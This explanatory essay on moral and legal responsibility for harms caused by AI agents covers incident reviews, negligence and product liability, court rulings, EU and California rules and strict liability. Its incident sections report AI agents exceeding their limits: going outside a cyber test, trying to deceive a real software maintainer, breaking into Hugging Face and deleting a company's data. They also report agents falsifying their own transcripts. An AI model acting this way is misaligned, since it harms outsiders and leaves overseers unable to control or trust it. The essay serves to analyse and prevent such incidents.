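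The faulty instructions don't explain everything, because in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the challenge properly and still went outside it. The choice of model seems to have mattered too. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went outside the challenge in nine of 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (about 3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of the responsibility therefore belongs to Anthropic, which trained the model that took most of the harmful actions.

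That doesn't reduce AISI's responsibility. AISI (2026) itself wrote in October that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Its staff contained the problem within about an hour of noticing it. Before then, the most serious attempt failed because a software maintainer outside AISI, who had not agreed to take part in the test, was suspicious and refused to cooperate.

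### How to review a bad outcome

The first step is to preserve the evidence, because logs may disappear within days and people's memories change once they know the outcome. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends standards for incident reports and for the records that developers and deploying organisations should keep for investigators.

Take the payroll run again, in which the agent read blank overtime fields as zero and 400 of 4,000 employees received too little. A reviewer could go through these questions in order:

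1. Was the goal sound, and could the agent reach it within its limits? Moving the records was a reasonable goal, but the brief didn't explain what a blank field meant.
2. Did the agent need all its permissions? It needed both computer systems and had no access to the bank, so the reviewer finds nothing wrong here.
3. Was a warning available, and whom did it reach? The agent had recorded its assumption about blank fields on page 11 of its report. The accountant received the report on Tuesday morning.
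4. Who accepted the result? The accountant signed without opening the comparison of old and new totals.
5. Who could have stopped it, and did they have the information, time and authority? The accountant could have refused to sign, but had only 20 minutes before the payroll deadline.
6. Who set the conditions that person worked under? The finance director had fixed the deadline and turned down a request for a second checker.

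The accountant had a useful amount of control and deserves some blame for not using it. The accountant looks like the culprit after question 4 but more like a crumple zone after question 5, because nobody can check 4,000 records in 20 minutes. However, one employee in ten was underpaid, so checking 20 records at random, at a minute each, would very probably have turned up at least one error. The finance director also deserves blame for leaving so little time.

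Two people can each be fully to blame for the same underpayment, so the reviewer doesn't have to divide a fixed amount of blame between them. The first person was just as careless even if the reviewer finds that someone else was also at fault.

It is hard to judge each decision only by what people could have known at the time, because people who know how something ended think the ending was more predictable than it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975. One remedy is to show an accountant from another company the record up to Tuesday morning, without revealing what happened next, and ask what they would do. If they would also have signed, the problem is more likely to be in the procedure than in the person who signed.

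Sometimes the answer to question 4 is "nobody". At PocketOS, nobody accepted the deletion because it took effect immediately. The reviewer should then ask who allowed the agent's actions to take effect without anyone accepting them, since that is also a human decision.

None of this should delay repairing the harm. The company can pay the 400 employees that week, even if it takes a month to find out who was at fault.

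### Should agents answer for what they do?

Some philosophers want to hold the agents accountable too. In "On the Morality of Artificial Agents" (2004), Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders argued that an artificial agent can be accountable for a harmful act, as its source, without being responsible for it as a person would be. People could respond by modifying, disconnecting or deleting the agent. Tigard's flexible view of responsibility also allows for this kind of accountability.

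OpenAI already did something like this when it stopped all training and use of the model that drove the Hugging Face break-in and locked away the copies. Correcting an agent can work better than punishing a person, because a developer can change the model and test the new version thousands of times in the situation where the old one failed.

It seems fair to say that agents can also have some duty to help keep a run safe. At OpenAI, several agents that saw the unauthorised messages recognised that the plan was wrong and refused to join in. The company is now training its models to ask for clarification or stop when a task proves impossible. An agent that reliably did this would have made the July incident less likely.

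The usual objection is that consequences don't affect an agent as they do a person. An accountant who could lose a licence has a reason to take care before signing, and feels the loss if it happens. When OpenAI locks a model away, the company loses research time, but there's no good evidence that the model loses anything it cares about. It's also unclear what one would punish. METR estimates that about 700 agents took part in the attack, each a temporary run of a model. Retraining the model changes later runs, but the runs that did the harm are already over. If agents turned out to have interests of their own, the objection would be weaker, but we would also have to ask whether punishing them was fair.

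Investigators also have to treat an agent's explanation of its own conduct with care. After the PocketOS deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and wrote "I guessed instead of verifying". Crane calls this a confession. It may well be accurate, but a model can write a convincing explanation whether or not it describes what caused the behaviour.

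*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem in a simulated recreation of AISI's test. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting weren't real. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said attacking would harm real people. The paper reports similar results with models from other developers.

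Written records of an agent's work can also be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, although OpenAI reports that the tampering it saw didn't affect the logs its own monitors read. A reviewer should treat an agent's account like a statement from a closely involved witness and compare it with records the agent couldn't alter.

On balance, it makes sense to require agents to report problems, stop when they should and explain what they did, but not to let their part in a failure reduce anyone else's responsibility. If the payroll manager could say that the agent was 60% to blame, the 400 employees would be left with only an apology from the agent, and companies would have a reason to give agents more decisions and people fewer.

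### Where a gap remains

Blame is easy to assign in the case of the clinic's patient. The manager adopted a calendar without reading the page about who would wait, which described this kind of delay to sick people. The manager is to blame, perhaps along with whoever gave the manager no time to read the page.

Suppose the manager had read everything, asked the doctors which patients could safely wait, and begun with a small trial, and the patient still lost her toes because of a rare complication. Nobody would be to blame. This can happen without machines too. Patients sometimes die even when their doctors are careful, and we don't usually say that medicine has a responsibility gap.

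A more distinctive gap appears when an agent does something that would be a serious wrong if a person did it. At AISI, an agent tried to deceive a real person. If an employee had done this, we would blame them for deceit. We can blame AISI's staff for being careless about internet access and monitoring, but none of them deceived anyone or wanted to, so there is still no one to blame for the deceit itself. John Danaher (2016) described a related problem, the "retribution gap", in which people want to see a wrongdoer punished but no suitable one exists. Someone whom an agent has deliberately misled may fairly feel that an apology for poor network settings doesn't match what happened to them.

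Tracing can also fail because of how an organisation works. At OpenAI, different people each had part of the warning. If each of them acted sensibly on what they knew, the most serious fault was in how the company shared information, and perhaps no individual deserves much blame. The company can still owe an explanation and a remedy, and the law sometimes makes a company pay without finding any person at fault.

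In other cases the gap is only a lack of evidence. If a company deletes its logs after a week, investigators may never learn who approved a restart. That person is still just as much to blame, and whoever chose to keep logs for only a week also bears some responsibility.

Gaps in responsibility that come from a lack of foresight tend to close with time. In early July 2026, a tester could honestly say they hadn't expected an agent to attack people outside a test. By the end of August, both OpenAI and AISI had published detailed accounts of agents doing so. Anyone who now runs a similar test with open internet access and nobody watching can't claim, as AISI could, that they didn't expect it.

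## Whom law and professional rules hold to account

A patient who loses two toes has to live with the injury whether or not anyone deserves moral blame for it. The law can make somebody compensate her, but she has to work out whom to sue and what to prove.

OpenAI staff described this problem long before agents could work for days. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues that the company published in December 2023, gives the example of a person who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the person notices too late to get a refund. The developer could have trained a more reliable model, and the company that built the assistant could have made it ask before buying anything. The user could have refused to let it spend money, and the airline could have required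 a human's consent. Each can therefore blame the others, and the one who ends up paying may have had no reasonable way to prevent the loss.

Shavit and colleagues argue that at least one person, company or other legal body should be accountable for every direct harm that would otherwise go uncompensated, so that somebody has a reason to prevent it. They propose that society agree in advance on what each party should do, such as testing the agent on the kind of work it will do, requiring approval for high-stakes actions, and perhaps pausing a long run until a person reauthorises it. After an accident, investigators could then see who had not done what was agreed.

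This would settle many disputes, but if everybody did what they had agreed to and the agent still caused harm, the method doesn't identify who should pay. The paper doesn't recommend a particular way to structure accountability.

To agree on duties, the parties also need to agree on what terms such as "deployer" mean. In OpenAI's paper, the deployer is the business that builds a product on top of a model, and the clinic would be a "user". In the European Union's AI Act, the deployer is the organisation that uses the system in its work, so the clinic would be the deployer and its supplier probably the "provider". If a contract assigns monitoring to "the deployer" without defining the term, the clinic and its supplier could each believe that the other is doing it.

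### What an injured person has to prove

The details vary by country, but most claims take one of four routes.

| Route | Who pays | What the claimant must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The careless person or organisation | A duty of care, a failure to take reasonable care, and harm that resulted from it |
| Employer's liability | The employer | An employee committed a legal wrong in the course of the job |
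| Product liability | Usually the manufacturer | A defect in the product, and harm that resulted from it |
| Contract | The other party to the contract | A promise, a breach of it, and a resulting loss |

In negligence, the argument is usually about what reasonable care required. The American judge Learned Hand suggested a test in 1947, in a case about a runaway barge. A person is careless if they skip a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

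**B < P × L**

Suppose giving the agent a copy of the calendar instead of the live one would cost the clinic $100 of staff time. If using the live calendar carries a one-in-500 chance of an injury costing $100,000, the expected loss is $200, so the clinic should make the copy. Courts rarely have such figures, and many don't use the formula at all. The formula resembles the delegation sum, except that L includes the patient's losses as well as the clinic's.

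The same test applies to supervision. People often miss an agent's hidden errors, so a court might excuse a deputy for missing one but still find the clinic careless for relying on a deputy who had no instructions.

An employer can be liable for a careless employee even if the employer itself was careful. But an AI agent isn't an employee, and it can't commit a legal wrong because it isn't a legal person. The patient's lawyer has to find a careless employee or show that the clinic itself was careless in its procedures. If every employee acted reasonably, the clinic can't be held liable through its employees, however badly the agent behaved.

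Product liability does not require the claimant to identify a careless person, but it does require a product and a defect. Courts long doubted whether software was a product. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims about a chatbot app go forward in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide. Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Order Can't Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* calls the ruling "a complete game-changer", although the court decided only that the claims could proceed.

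Contract claims are often the simplest, but they mainly help the parties to the contract, and the patient never signed the clinic's agreement with its software supplier. The clinic, which did sign it, may still recover little. Standard contracts limit damages to 12 months of fees, according to an insurance industry report cited in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?* (Goryachev, 2026). Under that limit, a clinic paying $300 a month could recover at most $3,600, even if it owes a patient $100,000.

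### Why an AI agent isn't an agent in law

In common law, an agent is somebody, such as an estate agent, who agrees to act for another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Both agent and principal must be legal persons, able to consent and to owe duties. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, therefore treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it.

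Using software instead of a human buyer can work against the user. If a human buyer orders ten times as many goods as a clinic authorised, the clinic can sometimes refuse the order, and the seller may have a claim against the buyer. If software places the same order, the seller has no one else to pursue, and a court is more likely to treat the order as the clinic's own. Nearly every US state has a law under which "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. A user who lets an agent shop for five days should assume that the purchases are binding.

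In other ways, the user is better off than an employer. An employer is automatically liable for a careless employee, but a user is not as automatically liable for a tool that goes wrong. In their essay *AI and Liability*, Schneier (2026) and the data scientist Nathan Sanders argue that the law should change this by treating an AI agent as an agent of whoever deploys it. Otherwise, they say, companies could replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI and escape responsibility for mistakes they would have to pay for if a person had made them.

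Applying agency law to AI agents could also give companies an excuse. PYMNTS, summarising an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, reports that courts will probably ask whether the company authorised the agent's conduct. A company could reply that it authorised the goal but not the method, which is true of almost everything an agent does during a long run. It seems fairer to the people affected to ask whether the company took reasonable care in giving the agent that goal and access.

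A software company, but not its software, can be a legal agent. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* describes *Mobley v. Workday*, a discrimination case about tools that screen job applicants. The court reasoned that an employer's supplier could be directly liable because its tools did part of the employer's hiring. Under that reasoning, a supplier that takes over a client's decisions may also take on some of the client's legal duties.

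None of this helps someone who can't find out whose agent it was. In *Binding Agent ID*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose that an agent carry cryptographic proof of the person it acts for and the program it is running. This could help when agents start other agents, but it wouldn't show whether the person behind an action was careful.

### What courts have decided

In the best-known case, a chatbot on Air Canada's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died in November 2022, that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But the airline didn't give the discount after travel. It refused a refund and argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot.

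In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal read Air Canada's defence as a claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told people because the chatbot was part of its website. But Moffatt, the customer, still had to prove negligence. The tribunal found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. It ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

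Lawyers cite the case far more often than its size would suggest. Business Law Today points out that a tribunal decided it, not a court. The tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and courts don't have to follow its decisions. The facts were also unusually simple, since Moffatt had a screenshot of the wrong answer and the airline had published the right one. A patient harmed by one of an agent's 6,000 actions would have much more trouble showing what happened.

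In two 2026 rulings, German courts held businesses or their managers responsible for false statements by their AI systems. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the Regional Court of Munich held Google directly liable on 9 June for AI summaries that falsely linked two publishers to scams. Google had argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this and treated the summaries as Google's own statements. In the other case, reported by DLA Piper (2026), a court held two doctors responsible for false claims by the chatbot of a company they manage. It allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the question was new.

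These cases are about what AI systems told people, but in August 2026 a US appeals court considered an agent's actions. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon for the user. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI off the site, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against hacking. A lower court had ordered Perplexity to stop.

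In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (2026), the Ninth Circuit cancelled that order on 4 August and sent the case back. The law punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The court held that "whoever" means a person, and that the assistant is a tool. On the evidence so far, it was the user who accessed Amazon, with the assistant's help. Perplexity's own servers never contacted Amazon's. The court added that an ambiguous criminal law should be read in the defendant's favour, and worried that Amazon's reading could make ordinary shoppers criminals.

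The judges stressed that their decision was narrow. They didn't decide whether Perplexity could be liable in other kinds of case, including negligence, or whether a company with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site. The users had also asked for specific acts on a specific website. In a run lasting days, somebody may give the agent only a goal, and the agent may choose which of many systems to enter, so it isn't obvious that the user "intentionally" accesses every system the agent enters. If an agent breaks into a system that nobody told it to enter, as happened at Hugging Face, a hacking law that requires a person's intention may be hard to apply, and the victim would probably do better to sue for negligence.

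### California removes one defence

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, addresses the excuse Air Canada seemed to be making. If someone sues over harm from AI, a defendant who developed, modified or used the AI may not argue that it "autonomously caused the harm". In a letter urging the governor to sign the bill, the University of San Diego (2025) cited the Canadian case as a sign of arguments to come.

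Under the law, the claimant still has to prove negligence or a defect, and the defendant may still argue that something else caused the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another person was at fault. In California, the clinic couldn't defend itself by arguing that the agent chose to double-book patients on its own, but it could argue that no reasonable clinic would have expected an agent to do that. It would need evidence for this second argument, and the evidence in this case is poor because overbooking is so common.

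Companies may also find it harder to argue that they could not have foreseen what an agent did. In *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility*, Monroy warns that jurors may see an agent's unexpected conduct as foreseeable and take it as a sign of inadequate safeguards. Companies can prepare by recording which risks they considered and what they did about them, though these records would also expose a company that identified a risk and ignored it.

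### Europe's delayed duties and Singapore's advice

The EU's AI Act sets duties for "high-risk" systems that apply before anything goes wrong. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. Under Article 26, the deployer must follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it seems dangerous, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months. A deputy who can stop the system but has no handover note wouldn't have the support Article 26 requires.

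These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and access to essential services, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as lifts. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, notes that the duties on human oversight haven't changed.

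The clinic's reminder system probably isn't high-risk under the EU AI Act. Annex III of the Act does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, and some that decide who is eligible for public healthcare. An organisation that repurposes an ordinary system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. If the clinic's manager added "and decide which emergency patients to see first" to the brief, that one change could make the clinic subject to those duties.

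The injured patient can claim compensation under the EU's new Product Liability Directive. The AI Act doesn't itself provide compensation and is mostly enforced by regulators. According to Agent Liability EU's *Who is liable when an AI agent makes a mistake*, the directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to put it into national law. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but needn't prove that the manufacturer was careless. If technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The manufacturer also stays liable for defects that its later updates introduce.

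Only natural persons can claim under the directive, so the clinic can't use it to recover its own losses. The directive covers death, injury, and damage to personal property and data, but not data used for professional purposes. A car rental company whose bookings disappeared would have to claim under its contract or for negligence.

Singapore has chosen voluntary guidance instead of new liability. The Infocomm Media Development Authority published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's access before use, divide responsibilities among the people and companies involved, and check whether human oversight still works in practice. It also advises them to require human approval at important checkpoints, such as before an irreversible action. This advice is close to what OpenAI's paper proposed in 2023. Organisations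 remain legally accountable for what their agents do, and a court could use the advice as evidence of what a careful organisation would have done, even though it is not binding.

### Rules that make a person sign

Some professions don't wait for harm. They refuse work unless a named person answers for it.

Every change to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, needs a "Signed-off-by" line, in which a named person certifies that they have the right to submit the code under its licence. The kernel's policy on AI assistants forbids AI agents from adding this line, because only a human can legally certify this. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. Contributors can disclose an agent's help in a separate "Assisted-by" line, which gives the AI tool and model version without implying that the agent is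 responsible for the code.

Scientific journals reached a similar position in 2023. In January, *Nature* announced that it wouldn't accept a language model as an author, because authorship carries accountability. In May, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors added that a chatbot can't be responsible for a paper's accuracy, integrity and originality. Human authors may use AI, but they must disclose it and take responsibility for the result.

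Courts were already enforcing such a rule on lawyers. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they filed a document citing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. Lawyers have a duty to check any document they sign, and these lawyers had stood by the invented cases after others questioned them. The judge didn't object to their use of AI.

A person can sign for work, and so accept responsibility for it, without understanding it. Bresnahan (2026), in *LLMs and the work of science*, argues that the use of AI reveals very little about whether research is good, and asks instead whether its authors "understand and accept responsibility for it". Someone can sign off on a days-long run in a second but may need weeks to understand the work. If an organisation demands a signature without allowing time to read the work, the signature identifies someone to blame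 but adds hardly any safety.

More specific signatures would help. The accountant in the payroll case could sign a statement that they had compared the totals and a random sample of 20 records but hadn't checked the pension fields. Somebody else would then have to check those fields or openly accept the risk. Similarly, for the Lean proofs, a mathematician can answer for the theorem's statement and the list of axioms, and let the kernel check the 13 million lines of proof.

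### Who gets the credit

Credit raises the same questions as blame when an agent does most of the work. If an agent can't be an author because it can't answer for mistakes, the credit must also go to people, who may disagree about which of them deserve it.

After OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026, the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster said the company had taken up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (September 2026), OpenAI denies seeing that work. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and the company says his prompts couldn't have influenced its model.

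In October 2026, OpenAI released an AI proof that the pure quantum version of Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts, Douglas, Gross and colleagues, accepted the proof in November. But in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (November 2026), they said that OpenAI hadn't properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests.

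A correct proof doesn't settle either dispute. Lean can confirm that each step follows from the last, but it can't show where the idea came from. To trace its origin, outsiders would need the prompts, the material the agents could read, and the dates. OpenAI holds most of these records in the Navier–Stokes case. A company that wants credit for a long agent run should keep such records so that others can check what happened, as it would after an accident.

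Credit and blame don't always go to the same people. A mathematician whose 2010 paper supplied the main idea deserves credit for the proof but no blame if the agents misapply it. But the people who chose the problem, directed the run and published the result can't fairly take credit for a success and blame the agents for a failure. Regulators seem to agree. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission, refuses to treat AI agents as independent actors.

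Companies can be consistent simply by following the rule for journals. The people named as responsible for a manuscript should be the ones who correct it, and they should be responsible for citing earlier work even if an agent wrote the references.

### The clinic's patient goes to court

The same injury could occur in two versions of the clinic's run. In both, a woman with an infected foot arrives for her appointment, finds that another patient has the same slot, and goes home unseen. She gets a new appointment three days later and loses two toes.

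The manager wrote only "reduce missed appointments" and gave the agent access to the live calendar. The woman sues the clinic for negligence. The clinic owed her a duty of care, and a careful manager would have foreseen the risk of overbooking and kept the agent away from the live calendar. Since the manager was doing their job, the clinic pays for the manager's carelessness. The developer has a good defence, because its product did roughly what the manager asked with the access it had. A doctor or receptionist who saw the foot and still sent her away might share the blame.

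She could still lose on causation, even if everyone agrees that the clinic was careless. Suppose the medical evidence is that treatment on the first day would have saved the toes in 40% of such cases. Many common-law courts require her to show that the delay more probably than not caused the loss, so 40% isn't enough. At 60%, she would normally receive full damages.

**A defect in the agent product.** This time the manager used the full brief and set the agent to "read only", but a faulty update from the developer let the agent change the live calendar despite that setting. The clinic had tested the setting before the run and had no warning of the fault. The woman's negligence claim against the clinic is now weak, although it would be stronger if receptionists had reported double bookings for two days and nobody had investigated.

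If the product went on the EU market after 9 December 2026, she can claim against the developer under the new directive. A "read only" setting that doesn't work is a clear defect, and she doesn't have to show that the developer tested the update carelessly. The clinic's contract with the supplier governs the clinic's own costs, such as overtime and calls to patients, and the limit on damages may leave the clinic paying most of them.

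A harder case lies between these two. Suppose the setting works, but the agent ignores a clear written instruction not to double-book, as it does once in 10,000 runs. The clinic relied on an instruction that agents nearly always follow. The developer can argue that no model is perfect and that its manual recommends technical limits. The directive's test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, and nobody yet knows how safe courts will expect an agent to be.

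This is how the duties fit together:

| Who | Answers to | For what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-giver | Employer | Foreseeable gaps in the brief; unnecessary access | Discipline, and occasionally a personal claim |
| Supervisor or assessor | Employer, and a professional body if licensed | Ignoring warnings; signing without a proper check | Discipline or loss of a licence |
| Deploying organisation | People affected, customers and regulators | Careless staff and its own poor procedures | Damages, fines or orders to stop |
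| Supplier | Deploying organisation | What the contract promises | Damages, often up to a limit |
| Developer | Injured people, business customers and regulators | Defects, careless design and broken promises | Damages, fines or withdrawal of the product |
| Person who signs code or a paper | The project, journal or court that receives it | Accuracy, rights and proper credit | Rejection, retraction or a fine |
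| AI agent | Nobody, in law | Nothing, in law | People can retrain it or switch it off |

Several rows can apply at once. The woman can sue the clinic and the developer together, and those two can argue over how much each pays. The clinic's manager may face discipline even if the woman's claim fails.

### Should liability depend on fault?

Strict liability makes a party pay for harm without proof that it was careless. The new EU directive applies a form of it to manufacturers of defective products. A broader rule could also make the deploying organisation pay whenever its agent injures an outsider, even if nobody was careless and the product had no defect.

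Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises the question behind such a rule. If reasonable care can't eliminate the risk that an agent will harm other people, is negligence an adequate way to deal with that harm? Suppose a company carries out 10,000 runs a year and earns $30 from each. Despite reasonable care, one run in 1,000 does $50,000 of damage to a stranger:

Company's gain: 10,000 × $30 = $300,000

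Strangers' loss: 10 × $50,000 = $500,000

Under negligence, the company owes nothing and continues the runs, whereas under strict liability it pays an average of $50 in damages per run, so it has a reason to do only the runs worth more than that. It would also look for safety measures that no court would have thought to require. Strict liability spares victims from searching logs that the company controls, which helps considerably when the important decision may be one of thousands and the supervisor could honestly have missed it.

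The most common objection is that strict liability would make useful agents too expensive. Schneier and Sanders accept that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers or doctors profitably if they are held responsible for them, and write, "We're OK with this outcome." Their position is reasonable if the agents do more harm than good, but many benefits of an agent's work go to people who don't pay the company. A clinic might abandon a plan that would help hundreds of patients because it would have to pay for every injury and would earn nothing from the improvement in health.

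Strict liability for AI alone could cause more injuries. For example, if a clinic's clerks injure 20 patients in every 10,000 runs of a task, and half of these injuries involve carelessness, the clinic pays for ten. If AI agents would injure only 15 but the clinic would have to pay for all of them, it will choose the clerks when other costs are equal, and five more patients will be hurt. Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the same rule to both kinds of work, though that would change the law far beyond AI.

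It is also unclear who should pay for an injury. The developer can improve the model for everyone and spread the cost over many customers, but it doesn't know that one clinic has connected the agent to a live calendar. The clinic knows this, but one serious injury might bankrupt it. Compulsory insurance would help cover the loss and give insurers a reason to ask about permissions and backups before a run starts, but insurers couldn't set sensible prices until they had seen enough accidents.

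The case for strict liability is strongest where an agent irreversibly harms an outsider who never agreed to the risk. The deploying organisation chose to run the agent and benefited from it, so it seems fairer for the organisation to bear the loss than the victim. If the product was defective, the organisation should be able to recover the money from the developer, and a contract shouldn't cap that amount at a year's fees. A negligence standard seems good enough for most other work, such as a report that a professional reads before using. Strict liability shouldn't depend on whether someone was supervising the run, because companies could then avoid it by hiring a nominal supervisor.
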